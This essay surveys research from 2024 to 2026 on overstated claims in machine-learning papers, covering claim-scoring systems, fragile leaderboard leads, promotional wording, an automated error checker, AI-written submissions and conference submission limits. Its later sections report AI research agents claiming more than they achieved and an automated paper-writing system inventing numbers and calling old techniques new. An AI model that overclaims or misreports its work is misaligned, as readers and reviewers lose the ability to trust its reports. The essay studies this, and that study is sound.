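The new track is narrower than the one Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment and limits it to claims published since 2025. The journal TMLR must first accept a critique, which then appears in the journal's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. The call does not provide for a link from the original paper to the critique or give the original authors a special role. But critics get to present their work at the main conference, which gives them a better reason than a blog post would to spend months checking someone else's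 result.

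## Measuring overstatement in papers, 2024 to 2026

A critic can spend months showing that one paper's claims go too far without learning how many other papers have the same fault. Since 2024, researchers have used language models and word counts to examine hundreds, thousands or millions of papers. Most measured something related to overstatement, such as promotional words or mistakes in formulas. One group tried to compare the wording of each claim with the evidence in the same paper.

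### From rigorous wording to supported claims

That group began by looking for signs of rigour in the way researchers write. For *On the Rigour of Scientific Writing*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2024) needed examples of rigorous papers. To identify them, they used the Research Excellence Framework, in which expert panels grade the research of British universities. They did not trust conference reviews for this, because the NeurIPS experiments had shown how often two committees disagree. Since the panels publish grades for each university rather than each paper, James and colleagues treated papers from universities with mostly top grades as more rigorous than those from universities with mostly lower grades.

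They trained a program on the abstracts and introductions of 988 of these papers, then ran it on about 38,000 papers from ICLR and ACL to find words associated with rigour. They reported that confident presentation, with verbs such as "show" and "demonstrate", made papers seem more rigorous, while uncertainty about probabilities made them seem less rigorous.

This result is awkward for anyone worried about overstatement, because an author can write "we demonstrate" whatever the experiments found. The program processed only the opening of each paper, so it could not check whether the evidence justified the authors' confidence. James and colleagues removed names and affiliations and masked words about the topic, but the program may still have learned how people write at Oxford or Imperial College London.

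For *RIGOURATE*, their 2026 system, James and colleagues compared each claim with the rest of the paper. They collected 659 papers from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS, keeping only those whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight language models then did the following:

1. They picked out the sentences in the abstract and introduction that state the authors' own findings or contributions. A majority vote produced 10,641 claims.
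2. They searched the rest of the paper for text, tables and figures that support each claim.
3. They gave each claim a score from 0, for wording that fits the evidence, to 1, for a clear overstatement.
4. They scored the claim again after reading a review of the paper, and repeated this for each review.

People who checked samples of this work found that the models had identified claims correctly in over 98% of 200 sentences, and supporting evidence in over 91% of 100 cases. The scores are harder to check, because careful readers can disagree about how far a claim goes. Two evaluators with doctoral-level training rated 30 claims on a five-point scale, and their agreement with the models' scores was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

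The models were therefore detecting something that people also see. But 30 claims are fewer than 0.3% of the total, and James and colleagues chose them across the whole range of scores. Agreeing that one claim is modest and another outrageous is easier than ranking the many claims in between.

After the models read a review, their score for a claim rose by only 0.028 on average. Scores that started below 0.3 rose in 73% of cases, and scores that started above 0.7 fell in 79%. James and colleagues think the reviews helped the models calibrate their judgements. However, almost any second measurement would produce some of this pattern, because an unusually high first score is partly luck and the next one tends to be lower.

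### One finding in four wordings

To test whether their system responds to wording, James and colleagues wrote several versions of a claim from a 2023 paper, leaving the evidence unchanged. One of the colleagues, Chenghao Xiao, had also written the 2023 paper, which was about embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent sentences. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and during training the points tended to move towards the origin, where every coordinate is zero.

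A smaller model, trained to imitate the scores of the original eight, rated the versions as follows:

| Claim, in paraphrase | Score |
|---|---|
| Movement towards the origin seems to be one of several processes that organise the points | 0.10 |
| The points move towards the origin, and more areas become better defined | 0.20 |
| The points consistently move inwards, which clarifies under-represented regions | 0.60 |
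| The authors formally prove that training makes the points converge at the origin | 0.85 |

The order is sensible, and so are most of the model's stated reasons. It flagged "consistently" because the evidence showed only a trend, and "formally prove" because the paper contained experiments and no proof. But a claim to have proved something without a proof is false, so the last row is a poor test of whether the system can detect exaggeration. The third row is a better test because the movement was real and only the description exaggerated it.

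On papers outside its training set, the small model's scores differed from the panel's average by a mean of 0.153. That is more than the gap between the first two rows, so the system can distinguish a cautious claim from a wild one but not two fairly cautious ones from each other. James and colleagues say people should treat a high score as a reason to look more closely at a paper, not to reject it.

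The score also covers incomplete reporting. The instructions to the models define overstatement as inflated language, but they also mention missing experimental details among the faults to look for. A paper that made a modest claim but omitted the learning rate could therefore lose marks.

All eight models might also share the same bias. Leaving out any one of them changed the average score by less than 0.02, so no single model dominated the panel, but the panel could still be wrong. Models can agree with one another and still contradict other measures. In *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026) had six language models rate how easy NeurIPS abstracts are to read. The models rated them as about equally readable from 1987 to 2022 and easier after that. But the abstracts had become harder to read according to all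 fifteen of the standard formulas the paper used, which are based on features such as word and sentence length.

James and colleagues did not turn their scores into a rate of overstatement. That would require a cut-off, and a cut-off such as 0.5 would mean little until people had judged many more claims near it. They also did not compare older papers with newer ones, or test their suggestion that pressure to publish can lead authors to put speed before rigour.

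### The share of abstracts that mention the state of the art

Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, studied a narrower kind of claim. Oh searched the abstracts of accepted papers at six conferences for the phrase "state of the art" and its variants. The percentages were:

| Conference | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 53.3% | 41.2% |
| AAAI | 36.8% | 36.4% |
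| ACL | 32.7% | 19.7% |
| ICLR | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| NeurIPS | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| ICML | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| All six together | 33.4% | 29.0% |

The share fell at four conferences and rose slightly at two. The overall share fell partly because CVPR, where the phrase is most common, now publishes a smaller fraction of the papers. If each conference had published the same fraction of the papers as in 2021, the overall share in 2025 would have been 30.4%.

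Over the same four years, the number of abstracts containing the phrase doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974, because the six conferences accepted far more papers. The share of abstracts containing it fell slightly. Researchers who follow all six conferences could mistake the field's growth for an increase in boasting, because they would see twice as many mentions of the state of the art.

The search measures claims of record scores only roughly. It counts abstracts that use the phrase without claiming a record, such as "we test three state-of-the-art models", and misses claims worded differently, such as "the best results to date". Authors may also have replaced the phrase with newer ones. Still, these figures give no evidence that claims of record scores became more common after 2021.

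### A lead that depends on one task

Oh's main argument is that claims of state-of-the-art performance often rest on thin evidence. Many benchmarks consist of several tasks, and a leaderboard ranks models by their average score. A higher average doesn't guarantee that a model wins by a meaningful amount, wins on most tasks, or would stay ahead without a few of the tasks, though readers may expect all three from a state-of-the-art model.

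Oh checked these expectations with three standard statistics. Suppose model A has a higher average than model B on a benchmark with k tasks. Let δ be A's lead on a task, which is negative if B does better. Let δ̄ be the average of these leads and s their standard deviation. Then:

effect size = δ̄ / s

win rate = (number of tasks on which A beats B) / k

breakdown point = (fewest tasks whose removal ends A's overall lead) / k

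Oh called A's lead fragile if the effect size was 0.2 or less, the win rate 60% or less, or the breakdown point 20% or less.

For example, suppose A beats B by 6 points on one task and loses by half a point on each of the other four. A is ahead by 0.8 points on average, and the standard deviation of the differences is about 2.9. The effect size is therefore about 0.28, and A passes on that measure. But A wins only one task in five, so it fails on the win rate. It also fails on the breakdown point, because B would be ahead by half a point without that task.

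Compare this with a model C that beats B by between 0.6 and 1 point on every task:

| | Leads over B on the five tasks | Average lead | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +6, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 20% | 20% |
| Model C | +1, +0.9, +0.8, +0.7, +0.6 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 100% | No removal reverses the lead |

A and C would be tied on a leaderboard that shows only averages, but someone choosing a model for a new task would have good reason to prefer C.

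Oh applied the three tests to public leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models, or among 14 models in the case of forecasting:

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Fragile leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | Knowledge of academic subjects | 57 | 39% |
| Open VLM | Images and text | 29 | 42% |
| LiveBench | Recent questions for language models | 21 | 44% |
| Open ASR | Speech recognition | 8 | 46% |
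| VBench | Video generation | 16 | 54% |
| TabArena, regression | Predicting numbers from tables | 13 | 58% |
| TabArena, multiclass | Sorting table entries into several classes | 8 | 59% |
| TabArena, binary | Sorting table entries into two classes | 30 | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | Forecasting | 72 | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | Forecasting | 72 | 75% |

Across all 1,702 pairs, about 52% of the leads were fragile. Oh counts ten benchmarks, but three are parts of TabArena and two score the same forecasts in different ways. Squaring the errors gives more weight to large ones, so a single difficult data set can decide which model comes first.

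Adding tasks to a benchmark does not necessarily make leads less fragile. When Oh used random subsets of the 57 MMLU subjects, the share of fragile leads was about the same with seven subjects as with all 57. Fragile leads were most common among the ten best models, where the scores are closest and authors are most likely to claim a record.

Oh sometimes goes beyond this evidence. Oh claims in one passage that the rates for all ten benchmarks stay above 50% even under a more lenient test. This cannot be true of each benchmark, because four are below 50% under the normal tests and a more lenient test cannot add failures.

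A bigger limitation is that Oh examined pairs of models on leaderboards, not the claims in papers. Twenty models form 190 pairs, but only 19 include the leader, and a paper claims a new state of the art only when its model takes the lead. The results therefore do not show that half of all state-of-the-art claims are overstated.

Whether a claim is overstated also depends on its wording. It may be accurate to say that A has the highest average on the benchmark but not that A is better than B at most of the benchmark's tasks. The meaning of "state of the art" is somewhere between these two claims, and Oh offers no evidence of how readers understand the phrase. A varied benchmark may also be working as intended when different models do best on different tasks.

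Oh's recommendation is easier to accept than the estimate of how common the problem is. Authors could write "ranks first on this benchmark" and report the win rate next to the average without running new experiments. Oh thinks they don't do this because publication pressure rewards bold claims and puts cautious authors at a disadvantage. The leaderboard data neither support nor undermine that explanation.

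### What promotional words can measure

Rangarajan and Krishnan looked for change over a longer period by counting words that advertise a result, known as promotional language. They used ten categories that Neil Millar and colleagues had developed from applications for American medical research grants. The categories include novelty, importance, rigour and scale.

In NeurIPS abstracts, promotional words rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, an increase of 54%. That is about one more promotional word in a 150-word abstract, which a reader would hardly notice, though the change is clear over thousands of papers. Words about novelty became about 2.2 times as common, and words about scale about three times as common. Promotional language also increased in arXiv papers outside machine learning, but more slowly.

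Promotional language has spread far beyond the machine-learning conferences. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted how often 139 of Millar's promotional words appeared in the abstracts of 17 million journal articles published between 2000 and 2024. The rate rose in all 23 fields they examined. Business had the highest rate for much of the period, but computer science has since overtaken it.

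Historians and chemists also write more promotionally, which a cause peculiar to machine-learning conferences cannot explain. The conferences might still explain why the rise has been steeper in machine learning. Cunningham and colleagues included only items labelled as journal articles, so their figure for computer science probably omits most of the papers machine-learning researchers care about.

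Comparisons between fields are also unreliable because some words on the list, which includes "novel", "robust", "efficient" and "diverse", can have technical meanings. A machine-learning researcher may call a method "robust" because it still works when the data change, and "efficient" because it needs less computing power, and readers can check both claims. Following one field over time avoids only part of this problem, because topics change too. If more people study robustness, the count will rise even if nobody has become more boastful. Cunningham and colleagues got similar results with two other lists combined, so their finding does not depend on one odd choice of words, though other lists may also contain words with technical meanings.

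Promotional words are also not the same as overstatement. The program counts words without checking them against the evidence, although Rangarajan and Krishnan describe their categories as capturing language that goes beyond the evidence. An author who calls a method "the first" of its kind may be right. The student with the bird photographs could write that the new layer "solves bird recognition", which is a wild exaggeration but contains no obvious promotional adjective. When Rangarajan and Krishnan ran the program on their own abstract, it found no promotional words, although the abstract argues firmly that NeurIPS should change its rules.

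A rising count could still be a useful warning if authors who use more of these words also overstate more. James and colleagues found that claims the models rated as more overstated contained more expressions of complete certainty, such as "fully" and "guaranteed", and slightly fewer words such as "show" and "demonstrate". A list of words that remove all doubt might therefore track overstatement better than a list of flattering adjectives, though nobody has tested this against human judgements on a large scale.

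### Growth and writing assistants

Rangarajan and Krishnan argue that the growth of machine learning alone does not explain their trends, because other fields on arXiv grew at comparable rates and changed less. Elsewhere, however, they describe growth outside machine learning as slower. If it was slower, the comparison does not separate the effect of working in machine learning from the effect of working in a fast-growing field. Even if the fields had grown at the same rate, they would still differ in other ways, such as press attention and commercial money.

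AI writing assistants are another possible cause. In both studies, promotional language rose faster after these tools became widely available in late 2022. Cunningham and colleagues tried to identify abstracts written with AI by looking for 300 words that language models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of recent abstracts with the most of these words contained about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the fewest.

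This does not prove that the assistants added the hype. Authors who like to promote their work may also be keener to use AI. The lists of AI-typical words and promotional words may also overlap, since "groundbreaking" is one of the words most typical of AI and could easily be on both. But if writing assistants do add adjectives, promotional language could keep rising even if every researcher had a permanent job, although the assistants cannot explain the rise before late 2022.

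### Whether reviewers reward promotion

Publication pressure gives authors a reason to exaggerate only if they think exaggeration helps them publish. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on this from *Nature Communications*, which covers all the natural sciences and publishes many of its reviews. Yang and Zhang collected 15,328 papers from 2016 to 2021, with the reviewers' comments.

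Yang and Zhang used a language model to find the sentences in each introduction that advertised the paper's contributions. They then measured how much of the introduction these sentences took up and how many promotional words they contained. To estimate how novel reviewers thought a paper was, they scored the reviewers' comments on its novelty, giving two points for clear praise, one for an ordinary comment and minus one for criticism.

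Yang and Zhang also needed a measure of novelty that did not depend on what authors or reviewers wrote about it, so they used each paper's reference list. A paper counts as more novel if it cites pairs of journals that rarely appear together, on the theory that new ideas often combine old ones from different places. They then divided the papers into three equal groups by this measure.

Yang and Zhang found a significant relationship between promotional words and better reviewer comments about novelty only in the most novel of their three groups of papers. The relationship was weak, and promotion together with the other factors in the analysis explained only about 1.3% of the variation in reviewers' comments. Among papers of middling novelty, reviewers disagreed more about those with more promotional words.

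Yang and Zhang conclude that excessive promotion "backfires" for less novel papers, but their results do not support this. The estimates for the least novel group were slightly positive and could easily have arisen by chance.

The study gives little support to the idea that authors can make reviewers think highly of an ordinary paper by promoting it. But it includes only papers that the journal accepted. If promotion helped some weak papers get accepted, or led reviewers to reject others, the data would not show the most important effects. Authors may also have toned down their introductions after reading the reviews. Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with earlier preprints and found that the statements about novelty had barely changed in more than 80% of them, so revision probably does not explain the whole result.

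It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to machine-learning conferences, where a volunteer may have to review four papers in a few weeks.

### Counting mistakes in published papers

Other researchers looked for errors instead of judging tone. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and ran it on 2,500 randomly chosen papers: 1,600 from ICLR (2018 to 2025), 500 from NeurIPS (2021 to 2025) and 400 from the journal TMLR (2022 to 2025).

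The model first searched each paper for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid proof steps and contradictions between the text and a table. In a second pass, it tried to remove false alarms and marked any mistakes that might affect the results or mislead readers. Bianchi and colleagues told it to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments.

It reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half of the mistakes involved mathematics. Many were trivial, such as the number of steps an algorithm ran for being listed as 500 in a paper's text and 1,000 in a table. Others were serious. A faulty step in probability theory undermined three of the four main theoretical results in a 2020 ICLR paper.

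Bianchi and colleagues reviewed all 316 mistakes that the checker had reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Some false alarms arose because software had misread a formula when converting the file to text. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

If those rates held for every paper, about 3.9 of the 4.66 reported mistakes would be real, and these would be 60% of the total, so the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. This estimate is rough because the 60 papers were not typical, since all had at least one mistake that the checker flagged as potentially serious, and because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

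The checker's list of potentially serious mistakes also differed from the human reviewers' list. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially serious and the reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The total count of mistakes is therefore more reliable than the count of serious ones.

A mistake differs from an exaggeration, though one can lead to the other. An abstract that announces a false theorem claims more than the paper has shown, even in the plainest language. One ICLR paper described a data set of about 300,000 pairs as containing 30 million, which overstated its size a hundredfold but looks like a slip. Most of the reported mistakes have no obvious connection with how strongly the authors presented their work. The checker would also not flag the bird student's 81%, which was correct.

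### More mistakes in newer papers

The average number of reported mistakes rose at all three venues. At NeurIPS it went from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, at ICLR from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025, and at TMLR from 5.0 in 2022 and 2023 to 5.5 in 2025. Because the same checker was used on old and new papers, this is better evidence of a change than comparing complaints from different decades.

Longer files could produce the same trend, because they contain more places to make a mistake. In 2024, NeurIPS began requiring authors to put their appendices in the main file. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on only the first ten pages of each paper. The number of mistakes still rose, so the new rule cannot explain the whole increase. The researchers did not make the same adjustment for ICLR or TMLR.

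A ten-page paper can hold more formulas and larger tables than it used to, which gives its authors more chances to make errors. An author who adds an unnecessary theorem to impress reviewers, a practice Lipton and Steinhardt described, may also add an error. More complicated pages could also cause more mistakes in the conversion software and increase the number of false alarms. Bianchi and colleagues measured the checker's accuracy for all years together, so their results don't rule this out.

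They suggest that authors racing to meet deadlines make more mistakes and that overloaded reviewers catch fewer of them. Both explanations are plausible. But the increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools and the arrival of many new authors, as well as the growth in submissions, so its timing cannot show which of these caused it.

### The journal without deadlines

TMLR offers a way to examine the part of this explanation that concerns deadlines, because authors can submit to it at any time. If rushing were the main cause of mistakes, TMLR papers should contain fewer. The checker reported more:

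| | ICLR | NeurIPS | TMLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2018–2025 | 2021–2025 | 2022–2025 |
| Average number of mistakes | 4.49 | 4.68 | 5.28 |
| Papers with a potentially serious mistake | 23.8% | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| Average number of mistakes in 2025 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

TMLR's average is higher partly because of the years sampled. Mistakes became more common over time, and the ICLR sample includes papers from 2018, four years before TMLR began. Among papers from 2025, TMLR's average fell between those of the two conferences. That year's samples had only about 100 to 200 papers per venue, so differences of a few tenths could easily be due to chance.

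Differences in paper length could also hide a benefit of working without deadlines. If TMLR papers in 2025 averaged 30 pages and NeurIPS papers 22, TMLR would have had 0.18 mistakes per page and NeurIPS 0.27. These page counts are invented, but they show how a journal with more careful authors could still have nearly as many mistakes per paper as a conference.

The comparison therefore provides no evidence that removing deadlines makes papers more accurate, but it is too crude to rule this out. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of publish or perish, because someone who needs three papers to get a job needs them whether or not the journal has a deadline. They may also send TMLR a paper they wrote in a hurry for a conference that rejected it. A fairer test would take researchers who published in both kinds of venue in the same year and compare the mistakes per page in their papers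 at each.

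## AI-written papers and new limits on submission, 2025 to 2026

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that authors make more mistakes when they rush to meet deadlines. By 2026, authors could also save time by giving an AI agent a research question, letting it run the experiments and write up the results, and submitting a paper they had barely read. Some of these papers may be sound, but checking one takes a reviewer about as long as before.

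### Cheap to write, slow to check

Peer review works only if papers take much longer to write than to review. Suppose the bird student spent 300 hours on the new layer and the paper about it, and four reviewers spent five hours each, a ratio of 15 to 1. If an AI agent cuts the student's work to ten hours, the reviewers spend twice as long on the paper as the student did. The student could then write thirty papers in 300 hours, which would need 600 hours of reviewing. These figures are invented, but any large cut in writing time has the same effect unless reviewing gets faster too.

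ICLR's organisers write that AI systems can now generate "paper-shaped objects" for people who cannot verify any of the main claims. They say that as jobs become more competitive, many established researchers also feel pressure to use these tools to produce far more papers than anyone can review.

Some results take little effort to check, no matter who or what produces them. For example, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a longstanding conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and mathematicians could verify it without knowing how the model had worked. But most machine-learning papers rest on experiments, which a reviewer must rerun to be sure of the results.

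### Invented references at ICLR 2026

ICLR allowed authors to use language models in 2026 if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. The organisers soon found references to publications that do not exist, a fault that was fairly easy to detect. Language models can make up such references, and an author who has read the works in the bibliography would notice.

ICLR used a program to extract the references from each submission and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The program raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign paper's title into English. Area chairs therefore checked the suspicious references, and the programme chairs then checked them again. At least three people looked at each suspect paper. The organisers rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference and let the authors appeal.

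ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4% of the valid ones, for violations of all kinds. The organisers say invented references partly explain the high number but give no separate count, so at most about 4% of valid submissions were caught this way. Checking references also can't catch a paper that cites real work correctly but makes up its results. The organisers also worried that some authors seemed to have submitted several slightly different versions of one paper, which is easier to do when a language model can paraphrase the text.

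### The NeurIPS position papers

The most detailed count of AI-written papers comes from the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a new method. Authors had to write these papers themselves and could use AI only for copy-editing and similarly small changes. NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking this rule and asked for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) had followed it.

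The organisers used Pangram, a commercial detector. It splits a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text and flags those above 75%. A paper's score is the percentage of its passages flagged. With these settings, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%, compared with 8.2% the year before.

A long passage can set off the detector even if AI wrote only part of it. The organisers therefore repeated the test with passages of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They went ahead with the shorter passages and combined the scores with other evidence:

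| Detector score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejection | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them above this score, or another rejected paper | Rejection | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Request for proof | 123 |

Authors whose papers fall in the last row could save them by supplying the version history, including a draft, written before they used AI, that already contained the paper's substance.

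Internal and external audits had found that the detector's false-positive rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, 969 human-written papers would produce about one false alarm. The organisers also ran the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, all written before ChatGPT's release, and none scored as high as 50%. This result supports a low error rate, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate of about 1%.

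To test whether the detector could tell forbidden uses of AI from permitted ones, the organisers took ten human-written passages and had a language model do everything from correcting the spelling to writing a replacement from scratch. The detector flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. Ten passages are too few to show how often it would flag honest authors who had asked for heavy copy-editing, which the organisers considered borderline. The detector also misses some AI-written papers. With the shorter passages, only seven of ten papers that ChatGPT had written scored 90% or more.

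Position papers are probably an extreme case, because they consist mostly of argument. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and data sets, 9.3% of a sample of 2026 submissions scored at least 90% on the longer passages. That was less than a quarter of the rate for position papers, but up from 0.8% the year before.

### A workshop that doubled in seven months

The organisers of a workshop at ICML 2026 used the same detector and also looked at what happened to the papers. The workshop covers mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. It received 801 submissions, up from 320 seven months earlier and 143 in 2024. Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24%, and they contained more AI-generated text than average. Although the organisers are specialists in the subject, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed.

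The workshop's organisers desk-rejected 59 papers for incomprehensible abstracts or blatantly invented references. Reviewers then rejected heavily AI-written papers much more often than the rest. Over 90% of the papers given a spotlight had fewer than a quarter of their passages flagged as AI-written. Reviewers were therefore catching many of the weak papers, but this took time, and they complained about it.

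Half of the reviews also contained at least one passage that looked AI-generated, and 17% looked AI-generated throughout. For 24 heavily AI-written papers, the organisers could compare an AI-generated review with a human-written one. The AI-generated reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average. This does not prove that AI reviewers favour AI-written papers, since they may score all papers more generously.

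### Tables waiting for results

Some papers contain evidence that their authors barely checked them. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, searched for papers in which the authors admit to reporting results nobody has measured. After checking the matches by hand, he listed 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and ten papers on arXiv in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026). One submission described the values in five of its tables as "simulated placeholder results". Others had blanks or "TBD" where the numbers should have been.

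Shah cautions that the statements do not establish whether anyone ran the experiments, whether AI wrote the papers or whether the authors meant to deceive. Twenty papers are also a tiny fraction of ICLR submissions. But only careless authors leave such a note in, and a paper whose author deleted it would look finished.

Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, also chose ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk about them. According to TMLR, most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editors had already judged these papers to be poor, so the result cannot be generalized to the typical author.

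### Whether AI-written papers overstate more

These counts don't measure overstatement. A detector identifies a style of writing, and a position paper written by a language model could make more modest claims than one written by a professor. To find out whether AI authors exaggerate, someone has to compare their claims with their results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, offers a little evidence. It tests whether models can invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye warn in the subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", that AI will claim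 more than it can do.

The test used one target, so it gives no general rate of overstatement. The warning still matters for the argument about causes, because a language model doesn't need papers to get a job, so any exaggeration it produces must have another cause. Models may learn to exaggerate from the papers they are trained on, or from training that rewards answers people like. Either way, a researcher under pressure who submits an agent's draft without correcting it could pass on an exaggeration that nobody intended.

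Earlier tests of automated research, several of which Liu and colleagues summarise in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, found plainer faults. In 2025 Beel and colleagues examined the AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana to produce whole papers. Coding errors ruined five of its twelve experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also described established techniques as new. Models have since improved a great deal, so these rates are out of date.

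A 2026 audit by Luo and colleagues is more worrying for peer review. They looked for faults such as choosing convenient benchmarks, letting test answers leak into the training data, and reporting only the best of many runs. Auditors judged correctly 53.7% of the time when they had only the manuscript, and 81.5% when they also had the code and records of the work. An abstract can accurately report a misleading table of results, so a system that compares claims with the rest of the paper, like the one James and colleagues built, would miss the problem.

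These studies show that AI systems can write papers that claim too much, but none applied the same test to human papers, so they do not establish that AI-written papers are worse. Human authors also tune their own methods more than the baseline and report the best run. To compare the two fairly, researchers could give people and language models the same experimental results, ask both for an abstract, and have judges score the claims without knowing who wrote them.

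### Little change in 2.5 million papers

If AI had badly damaged research, the damage might be visible across whole disciplines. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025, including 440,000 in computer science. For each of many features, they tested whether the trend line changed slope in 2022.

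Vocabulary changed after 2022, when 796 of 14,484 common words became significantly more frequent and 199 less frequent, with the largest shifts in computer science. Most of the other trends continued from earlier years. Computer science papers had been growing more alike in topic since well before 2022, and this happened slightly more slowly afterwards. They had also long been moving towards the same standard sections. Technical terms became denser in every field, which Bekkerman and colleagues take as a sign that AI has not diluted scientific writing.

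The study usefully counters alarm based on a few fashionable words, but it is much weaker evidence about rigour because it did not check whether any claim was true or any experiment fair. An AI agent can easily produce a paper with the standard sections and plenty of technical terms, so a paper full of invented results could score well on these measures. The words that spread most after 2022 include "establish", "confirm" and "rigor", while "show" declined, which could reflect either more careful research or more confident prose.

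The data also stop at the end of 2025. The NeurIPS figures suggest that authors began leaving much more of the writing to language models in 2026, and Bekkerman and colleagues call the speed of adoption concerning. They did find that output in computer science grew faster after 2022, which they associate with language models.

### A model of careless authors and careless reviewers

Liu and colleagues' simulation, in which authors and reviewers adapt to each other, shows how cheaper writing could matter even if reviewing has not yet got worse. An author's payoff from one submission, whether exploratory or designed for acceptance, is

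B × p − c

where B is the value of an acceptance, p the chance of getting one and c the cost of producing the paper. In their main example B is 1, and a paper designed for acceptance costs 0.1, half as much as an exploratory one:

| | If all reviews are careful | If all reviews are superficial |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for acceptance: chance of acceptance | 45% | 65% |
| Designed for acceptance: payoff | 0.35 | 0.55 |
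| Exploratory: chance of acceptance | 65% | 45% |
| Exploratory: payoff | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two payoffs are equal when a quarter of reviews are superficial. Above that share, authors do better by aiming for acceptance, even if most reviewers are still careful. If both kinds of paper took the same effort to produce, the threshold would be half. When papers aimed at acceptance take less effort, a smaller share of superficial reviews is therefore enough to make them the better choice.

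Higher output has an even stronger effect. If authors who aim for acceptance can submit two papers in the time an exploratory paper takes, they earn 0.70 when every reviewer is careful, while authors who explore earn 0.45. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, careful research then stops being stable even without a decline in reviewing.

Liu and colleagues assume that a paper designed for acceptance is worth 60% as much to science as an exploratory one. With these values, the careless system accepts as many papers as the careful one but produces 40% less scientific value, a loss that a count of publications would not show. The size of the loss follows directly from the assumed 60%. When they set the value at 120%, the careless system produced more scientific value than the careful one.

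The remedies they tested change the incentives. In the example, authors would return to exploratory work if the conference paid for independent, careful checks of more than three quarters of papers. A large enough reward for careful reviewing would also work, and it could end once the new habits sustained themselves, but the old habits would return if it ended too early. These thresholds depend on invented inputs, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model still gives a reason to limit submissions, since an author who may submit only one paper cannot benefit from writing two.

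### Twenty papers, or one

ICLR introduced two limits for its 2027 conference. An author may appear on at most 20 submissions, and on only one that has no eligible reciprocal reviewer among its authors. An eligible reciprocal reviewer is an author with at least one paper accepted at a recognised conference or journal. If anyone is still over a limit at the deadline, the organisers reject the excess papers at random.

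The organisers based the second limit on data from 2026, when 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. About 40% of these papers came from people who had submitted more than one. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted those that went to full review at about half the rate of papers by committee members.

The organisers counted papers whose authors did not serve on the committee in 2026. This is not quite the group the rule covers, because some of those authors may have had the publications to qualify. One would also expect beginners to have a low acceptance rate, whether or not they used AI. The organisers say that many of the papers clearly contained poor or AI-generated material, but that many others were excellent.

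The most obvious objection to the 20-paper limit is that it affects almost no one, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it the year before. The chairs agree that 20 is too high and find it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to so many papers. They did not set a lower limit because junior researchers cannot always control which papers their supervisor joins, and a strict limit at short notice could have kept them from submitting a paper. They also point out that no author had more than 20 papers accepted, so the limit should push large groups to choose their best work.

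Newcomers have more to lose from the rule. A doctoral student with three good papers and no qualified co-author can submit only one of them, while a professor can submit 20. The chairs acknowledge that the rule will also hurt established researchers from other fields and junior researchers whose good papers were rejected earlier because of bad reviews. They argue that without limits, everyone's papers, including those of newcomers, would get worse reviews. This is plausible, but the harm falls on identifiable people, and the benefit depends on reviewers using the time they save to read more carefully.

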